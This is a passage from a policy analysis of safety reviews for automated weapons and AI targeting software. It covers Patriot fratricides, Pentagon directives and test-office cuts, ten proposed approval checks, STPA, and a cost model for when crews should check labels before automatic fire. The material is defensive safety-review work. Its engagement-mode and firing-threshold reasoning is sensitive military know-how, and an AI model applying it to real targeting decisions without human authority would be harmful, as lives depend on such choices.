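MIL-STD-882, the system safety standard, sets out how a programme finds hazards, estimates their severity and likelihood, reduces them, and gets a named authority to accept the remaining risk. It covers changes after fielding well, because it requires the programme office to keep looking for new hazards as the users, software, connections and missions change. Its weakness here is that somebody must first recognise the mismatch as a hazard, which the Patriot's project office failed to do with the clock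 error in 1991.

Two further standards concern the crew's equipment and work. MIL-STD-1472 contains design criteria for equipment, including controls, labels, displays and alarms. A console can meet all of them and still show a missile symbol for an aircraft. MIL-STD-46855 has analysts start from a mission scenario, list the functions the mission requires, divide them between people and machines, and test whether people can do their share. This standard comes closest to requiring a written operating concept, but the analysis depends on the scenario, and a single baseline scenario can repeat the designers' own assumptions. Military standards of this kind generally bind a contractor only if the contract invokes them, and managers may tailor them.

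Britain's JSP 936, published in November 2024, applies to the Ministry of Defence's use of AI in general, so it covers a target-listing program whether or not the program counts as a weapon. It implements the ministry's ethical principles for AI, including reliability, which requires staff to keep reviewing a system's performance limits, particularly when they deploy it in a new context.

The table compares the six rules, using the latest editions we could establish. We have not confirmed whether any of the standards was reissued during 2026.

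| Rule and edition | Must officials write down the assumed mission? | Must they test crews in realistic conditions? | Does a change of mission or software reopen the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Partly, as a concept of employment | Yes, but with no required success rate | Yes, if substantial, but not for exempt weapons |
| Instruction 5000.95 (2022) | Indirectly, through planning | Yes, as part of test planning | It is a continuing duty, not a fresh review |
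| MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023) | Partly, in the hazard analysis | Only where a safeguard depends on the crew | Yes, for both |
| MIL-STD-1472H (2020) | No | No, it supplies design criteria | Only for the equipment that changes |
| MIL-STD-46855A (2011) | Yes, as a scenario | Yes, for the crew's tasks | Only if the contract requires new analysis |
| JSP 936, Part 1 (2024) | Yes, as the intended use | Partly, as evidence that people can use the AI | Yes, for a new context |

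### Software that proposes targets

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", which excludes the McCain's steering console and the GPS receiver near Kandahar. Maven, which Americans for Responsible Innovation calls "a non-lethal application with lethal implications", is harder to place. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for "prioritizing selected targets", which is much of what Maven does. But when that function runs on a headquarters computer instead of in a launcher, the department can argue that it is not part of a weapon.

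CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's requirements for realistic testing, clear displays and monitoring would then apply to it. That change alone would not require senior officials to review the software, because it would be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from their review, as long as a person approves each target.

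The safety standard may not fill the gap. It grades software by how much control it has over hazards, from full control down to no effect on safety. A program that only supplies information can still count if operators rely on it to prevent a mishap, which the standard defines as unintentional harm. But a programme office could argue that a strike on a wrongly described building is a deliberate use of force and so a matter for intelligence staff. On that reading, the outdated record of the school in Minab would not count as a safety hazard.

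The remaining protection is mostly a 2021 memo on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the memo's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

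According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the military revised its targeting principles in April 2026 to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If commanders adopted the new arrangement for a program like Maven, its operating philosophy would change from people acting on the machine's advice to people having to stop the machine. Such a change could make an exempt semi-autonomous weapon subject to senior approval, but it would not trigger an equivalent review for software outside the directive.

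### Faster approvals

Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. The memo, as quoted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, bars the services from reviewing a system's safety again if its configuration and use case are the same, "unless a material change creates a new risk". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, and that officials can issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November he issued a "corrected copy" of what appears to be the same guidance.

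Repeating an identical review makes nobody safer, and a base without defences is in danger while it waits. But it is hard to decide what counts as identical. Suppose the Army clears a system to defend a remote desert base and then installs it at a base beside a busy airport. The equipment and the use case are the same, but a rare misclassification that was harmless in the desert could now bring down an airliner. The memo allows a new review if somebody recognises the air traffic as a material change.

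A separate instruction on software took effect on 8 September. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This should catch some coding mistakes, but a code reviewer cannot tell whether a correct change will mislead a crew trained on the previous version.

Congress may tighten the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a central store of data on failures and near misses. With such a store, units in Kuwait might have received the warning about false missile tracks from the Patriot battery in Jordan before the 2003 war. The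 Senate committee finished its draft in June, and the bill is not yet law.

### The cuts to the test office

Both the directive and the Senate draft rely on DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. The services' own agencies run most trials, while DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and reports on the results. Under the directive, it also decides how much new testing a weapon needs after a software change.

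In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes. In its budget request in 2026, the department proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

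The services do test their own weapons, so the department has a point about duplication. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to accept promises of later fixes, as the Army did with the Patriot's Build 6 software. Even after the cuts, DOT&E's annual report of March 2026 contradicted the Army's account of testing on the new battle command system. It is too early to measure what the office now misses. The loss would probably show first in work that needs observers on site, such as watching whether crews catch a wrong label, because a small staff can still check hit rates from the services' data.

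Some testing may also move to a command with an interest in fielding the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority. Its testers would know the equipment and the crews well, which DOT&E's smaller staff may not. But they would work for the commander whose budget depends on fielding the systems they test.

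## The checks a design review should apply

The current rules require reviews but seldom specify what result should fail a system. Each of the ten checks below includes a question, the evidence a reviewer should demand, and a result that should stop approval until someone fixes the problem or restricts the system's use. Published recommendations at least partly support most of the checks. The demand for written numbers, the calculation of false engagements, and the stopping results for all ten checks are inferences from the accidents.

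### The mission

1. *Are the mission assumptions written as numbers?* The design team should hand over one page with the figures it designed for. These include enemy missiles and friendly flights per day, the speed of the fastest target, the hours between restarts, the seconds a crew has to decide, the crew's size and training, and the data links it needs. Next to each figure belongs the most extreme value at which anyone has tested the system. Approval should stop if an entry is a phrase like "very long run times", the Army's warning to Patriot crews before the Dhahran attack. Thomas Christie, then the Pentagon's test director, recommended a way to find such limits in DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002*. In "lead-the-fleet" testing, a few systems run harder than the rest so that faults appear there first. A Patriot that tracked fast targets for a week at a test range would probably have exposed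 the clock error.

2. *Do the numbers match the theatre now planned?* The reviewer needs figures for the coming operation from intelligence staff and air planners, to set beside the designers' figures. If a planned figure lies outside the tested range, the system should not go until someone tests it there or limits its use. The Patriot's generic criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which the Ministry of Defence inquiry criticised after the Tornado's loss, would have failed this check. A match also expires. Christie warned that there was no longer "a single relevant scenario, or expected place, for the next conflict", and Kahn and colleagues advise organisations to review their policies regularly as technology changes.

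3. *How many false engagements follow from the expected traffic?* Let *F* be the number of friendly flights, *f* the chance that the software labels any one of them a target, and *c* the chance that the crew catches the error. The expected number of false engagements is *Ff*(1 − *c*). Approval should stop if nobody has measured *f* and *c*, or if the result is higher than the operational commander has accepted in writing. Both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 teach this check. Measuring *f* takes a lot of data. Testers who see no errors in *n* flights can be 95 per cent confident only that *f* is below about 3/*n*, so to show a rate under 1 in 30,000 they need some 90,000 flights without an error. Few exercises could supply that many, but testers can record ordinary air traffic and replay it through each new version of the software. At 1,000 flights a day, 90 days of recordings would be enough,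 provided they include aircraft with dead transponders.

### The crew's work and equipment

4. *Which tasks does the design leave to people, and do they have time for them?* Hawley's recommendation to re-examine operators' roles supports this check. The reviewer should ask for a list of the tasks and the time that ordinary crews took over each in a trial. Approval should stop if the slowest crews need longer than the mission allows, or if the times are only estimates. The tactical director on 2 April 2003 may have had less than ten seconds to abort his interceptors. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 Max. As Kahn and colleagues recount, its hazard analysis assumed how pilots would respond if new flight-control software activated unintentionally. On three flights the pilots responded differently, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

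5. *Does the display show trends and contrary evidence?* Testers can plant a wrongly labeled track and time how long crews take to find the fact that contradicts the label. The design fails if many crews don't find it before they would have to fire. They are unlikely to if they must compare a reading with one they remember, as the Vincennes's crew had to do to see that the airliner was climbing. Admirals Fogarty and Crowe both recommended better altitude displays after that shootdown. But extra information can also bury what matters. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, its pilots faced so many alerts at once that they struggled to recognise the stall. A redesigned display therefore needs the same trial as the old one.

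6. *Are defaults, modes and transfers of control safe?* The reviewer should ask for a grid that lists every order and button against every mode and gives the effect of each combination. It should also cover a power failure, a restart and a transfer to another console. Approval should stop if an action that is harmless in one mode fires a weapon in another without a plain warning. It should also stop if a default can silently replace a value that someone chose for the mission, as happened with the GPS receiver near Kandahar and the rudder of the McCain. The NTSB's recommendation on steering modes covers part of this check, but only for destroyers.

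7. *Can the crew see that identification or a data link has failed?* During an exercise, testers should disable each source of identification in turn without telling the crew. If the crew takes the resulting silence as a sign of an enemy, as the Gettysburg's watch did, the system is not ready. After the Tornado's loss, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and the same reasoning applies to the equipment that sends the challenge. A lack of complaints proves little. A British missile unit regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and reported no fault on the Tornado, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during its mission.

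### Testing and authority

8. *Have ordinary crews faced surprises in a test?* Hawley quotes an extract from the Defense Science Board's full report that calls for training with "unbriefed surprises", and tests need them too. The crews should come from ordinary units with standard training, and the reviewer should see how many planted errors they caught. Approval should stop if they caught fewer than the design relies on, or if planners simplified events to suit them, as in the Build 6 test. Hawley borrows GAO's term "hollow test" for one that satisfies the requirement to hold a test but adds no knowledge of the system. A successful flight test can also leave out the hard part. In one missile defence trial, an Aegis ship missed its target, but the Missile Defense Agency had not arranged for Patriot to engage missiles that the other systems missed, although DOT&E had recommended it.

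9. *Have known faults reached training and procedures?* For every open fault, the programme should be able to point to a page in the manual and a drill. The reviewer should then pick a few operators at random and ask them to explain each fault that could cause a false engagement. If they can't, approval should stop. Patriot testers knew about misclassified tracks long before the crews of 2003 did. Hawley argued that the Army should treat training faults as seriously as equipment faults, but the lesson was slow to take hold. More than a decade after the shootdowns, DOT&E still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

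10. *Who can stop fielding, and what reopens the review?* The reviewer needs the name of someone who can refuse approval, can order changes to training as well as equipment, and does not answer to the programme manager. Build 6 had nobody with all those powers. The reviewer also needs a list of changes that reopen the review, such as a doubling of friendly traffic or the loss of a data link. Without both, approval should stop. Christie complained of a major programme office implying that an operational test was irrelevant after 18 months because the system had changed so much. If the office was right, any approval based on that test had expired too.

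### Hazards that a list misses

A list like this covers only known kinds of error. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts instead from the commands that control a system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the method's handbook, which attributes some accidents to unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI, that every part of a control loop can work properly while the surroundings make a command unsafe.

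The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a friendly aircrew or a missile strike on troops. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. For each command, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe. Finally, they work out why someone might give the command in those situations and change the design accordingly.

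The handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the order to bring launchers from standby to ready, which Patriot commanders relied on after the Tornado's loss.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A real missile arrives while the launchers are on standby |
| Someone gives it | The system is in automatic mode and the track is false, so a launcher fires |
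| It comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The order comes before anyone has checked the track's speed |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The launchers stay ready after the threat has passed, and fire at the next false track |

The second example is what killed Lieutenant White. Analysts would only have had to consider the order in each of the system's modes, without foreseeing his flight or the false track. They would then have asked why a director might give the order in the wrong mode. He might not know which mode the batteries were in, or might take "ready" to mean that another order had to follow. Either reason suggests a remedy, such as switching to semi-automatic mode before anyone readies a launcher.

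*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes analysts repeating the process whenever they change the controls. In 2003 that would have meant analysing the standby rule before using it. The rule was a safety measure, so people had little reason to look for a new danger in it.

STPA is labour-intensive and needs experts. For a system with 20 commands, checking the four ways each command could be unsafe in ten situations means examining 800 combinations. A battalion at war could not examine them all, but it could spend an hour on the one order it was about to change. The two 2025 papers on STPA tools propose using language models for part of the work, but analysts would then have to guard against automation bias in their own analysis.

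STPA also does not show how often an unsafe command will occur. One that will occur every week looks the same in the analysis as one that will occur once a century, so reviewers still need to estimate how many false engagements to expect.

### A Patriot battery in March 2003

Much of the public argument about Patriot before the war was over whether its new interceptor worked. Boese (2002), in *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings*, reported that the PAC-3 had failed in each of its last four intercept tests. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who oversaw missile defence programmes, still advised against halting its deployment. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, told FlightGlobal that all but one of the six PAC-3 missiles fired in operational testing had worked, and that most of the problems had other causes, such as a failed launch generator. The two accounts are compatible,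 since a launcher without power cannot fire a working missile.

Both the older and the newer interceptors worked well against Iraqi missiles in the war, so a reviewer guided by the headlines would have worried about the wrong part of the system. The table applies the ten checks to a battery about to deploy, using only facts that someone in the Army, the Pentagon or the unit could have known in early March 2003.

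| Check | What people could have known | Result and remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written numbers | The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, with no published limit on friendly traffic | Fail. Get daily flight estimates from the air planners |
| 2. Match with the theatre | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were generic | Fail. Narrow them, or require a person to approve these shots |
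| 3. False engagements | Tests had found misclassified tracks, and a battery in Jordan had seen false ones | Fail. Count false tracks at every battery already in the region |
| 4. Human tasks and time | Early studies had found that automatic mode handled ambiguous aircraft badly | Fail. Make the speed check a set task and time crews doing it |
| 5. Display | A track's speed was in a separate panel | Fail. Keep that panel open for every missile symbol |
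| 6. Defaults and modes | Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Fail. Choose the mode for each type of target |
| 7. Visible failures | Mode IV had done badly in exercises, and some equipment was still in transit | Fail. Hold fire on anti-radiation labels until links and IFF codes are in place |
| 8. Surprises | Crews practised routines and generic threats | Fail. Run false-alarm drills in Kuwait |
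| 9. Known faults | Training did not cover misclassification | Fail. Brief every crew before it goes on duty |
| 10. Authority | The Army had put off full-rate production but kept buying missiles | Unclear. Name a commander who can restrict firing |

The reviewer would also have wanted the combined operational and live-fire test report on the PAC-3 that DOT&E listed for October 2002. The testers, the battery in Jordan, the intelligence staff and the unit's supply officer each had part of this information, but no single office seems to have had all of it.

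Even if the battery had failed nine checks, the sensible result would have been permission to deploy it with restrictions, because commanders expected missiles, possibly with chemical warheads, and Iraq did fire some. Most of the restrictions needed staff time rather than new equipment. Changing the classification criteria would have taken longer, though programmers had corrected the Patriot's clock within days in 1991.

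These restrictions would have been more likely to save the Tornado than the F/A-18. The Tornado appeared to threaten only the battery itself, and by the British account the soldiers had about a minute to act. A rule to check the speed first, or to wait for a working link, might well have been enough. The case of White's F/A-18 is harder because, if radar interference created a track that moved like a missile, as Hawley came to believe, the speed would have seemed to confirm the label. The standby rule also came into use only after the battery had deployed, so only a requirement to reopen the review could have caught it.

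The exercise does not prove that the checks work, because several of them come from these same shootdowns. In a fairer test, reviewers would apply the ten questions to many systems, some with long safe records, without knowing which systems had failed. If the safe systems failed as many checks as the others, the list would be raising too many false alarms.

### When an operator's check does more harm than good

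The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control for the Patriot. Whether that improves safety depends on how many mistakes the crew catches by checking and how many real missiles it fails to intercept because it was checking.

Let *p* be the share of missile labels that are right and *c* the chance that a check catches a wrong one. Let *d* be the chance that checking lets a real missile through, because the crew runs out of time or rejects a correct label. Let *M* be the loss when a missile gets through and *A* the loss when the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft. Assume for now that interceptors always hit.

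If the system fires at every label, the average loss per label is (1 − *p*)*A*. If the crew checks first, it is *pdM* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*A*. Checking is therefore better when *pdM* < (1 − *p*)*cA*, which is the same as

*p* < *cA* / (*cA* + *dM*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. The crew should check before firing if the share of correct labels is below this threshold, while automatic fire causes less harm if the share is above it. The next table gives the threshold for a crew that catches 90 per cent of wrong labels.

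| Chance that checking lets a real missile through | *M* equal to *A* | *M* 10 times *A* | *M* 100 times *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 47 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 75 per cent | 23 per cent | 3 per cent |

In 2003, nine of the 11 targets (82 per cent) that US Patriots engaged were real missiles. Suppose 82 per cent of labels are right in each column. If the crew is defending only itself and the losses are equal, checking is better unless it lets through well over a tenth of real missiles. If the missile may be carrying a chemical warhead towards a crowded base, and *M* is 100 times *A*, automatic fire is better in every row, and more operator control would lead to more deaths on average, even with a crew that catches nine wrong labels in ten.

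The 82 per cent, however, covers only the shots that crews allowed. If the screens showed 200 false missile tracks beside the nine real ones, only about 4 per cent of labels were right, and checking is better in every cell of the table except the bottom right. In a mass attack where nearly every label is right, automatic fire is better in every cell. The decision can depend on the share of correct labels alone, so a reviewer needs to know what appears on the screens before the crew filters it.

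Interceptors also miss. If one stops a missile with probability *q*, then *qM* replaces *M*. This raises the threshold, because the battery gives up less by waiting when its shot might have failed anyway. But losing a radar to an anti-radiation missile can leave a whole area undefended. *M* is then much larger than the loss of the battery's own soldiers, and the first column is the wrong one to use.

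Using one firing mode for all targets is therefore hard to justify. A battery could require a person to approve shots at targets the computer has labeled anti-radiation missiles, but let the computer fire at ballistic missiles without approval when many arrive together. If a crew has 60 seconds and each check takes ten seconds, it can check the labels on six targets, so it might switch to automatic mode when a seventh appears.

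This rule can still fail if a battery switches modes by counting the missile symbols on its screen. Riggs says 15 missiles appeared on one screen the day after White's death, and that count would have put the battery into automatic mode when doing so was most dangerous. The switch should depend on evidence from outside the battery, such as a launch warning from another type of sensor.

### Cost, delay and box-ticking

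Christie acknowledged in the 2002 report that the cost of testing complex systems tempts managers to skimp on it, but he argued that avoiding tests "only delays the recognition of problems and increases the cost to fix them." Hawley gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Automation System for air traffic control, which met what he calls a "safety veto" in the 1990s after more than $3.5 billion of spending. Controllers were reluctant to accept it, and test results suggested that it might not be reliable enough. One expensive failure doesn't prove that early reviews save money overall, because reviews that find nothing also cost money.

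The page of assumptions, the grid of modes and the random questions to operators take only some staff time. Recording months of air traffic and planting errors in crew tests require far more resources, so a reviewer could reserve them for systems that can kill someone within seconds of a wrong label.

Delay is a more serious objection in wartime. Christie agreed in principle that new equipment should reach the forces as soon as possible, and admitted that testers could not work fast enough to meet the schedules programmes wanted. A reviewer should compare the harm expected from using the system now with the harm expected from going without it during the delay. Restricting how the system is used often avoids having to choose between the two, as it could have for the battery in March 2003.

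Managers can also choose to go ahead despite a known problem. In 2014 the Patriot's radar did not meet its reliability requirement. DOT&E reported that, because of the schedule, the system was heading into an operational test before a replacement radar was ready, and that management had accepted the risk to the test. Accepting that risk is defensible if managers also limit what anyone may conclude from the results. Otherwise, the test can become another reason to approve a system with the same fault.

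The evidence for the third objection, box-ticking, is strong. The Patriot went through some 20 years of human factors assessments before anyone asked how its reviewers had missed the problem. Compliance is also a poor measure of safety. According to American Forces Press Service, US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", so a reviewer who checked only whether soldiers followed the rules would have passed them.

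A determined programme office could fill in all ten answers too. Planted errors make this harder, because the office does not control how many the crew catches. It also helps to ask the team under what conditions it would turn the automatic mode off, which is not a question on the form. A team that knows its system's limits can answer with a number of flights or a list of broken links. If the team answers that the mode is always safe, the reviewer should look again at the tests.

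Asking better questions does not give a design review the authority to act on the answers. Hawley adapts the engineer Kim Vicente's ladder of design levels, which starts with physical design, such as the size and shape of equipment, and moves up through the crew's thinking, teamwork, organisation and politics. He found that Army culture, budgets and regulations at the levels of organisation and politics obstructed training fixes lower down, and he rated the hardest problems "very hard/impossible". If a senior official overrules a failed check, the review should record the official's name, the reason, and the number of false engagements the official has agreed to accept.
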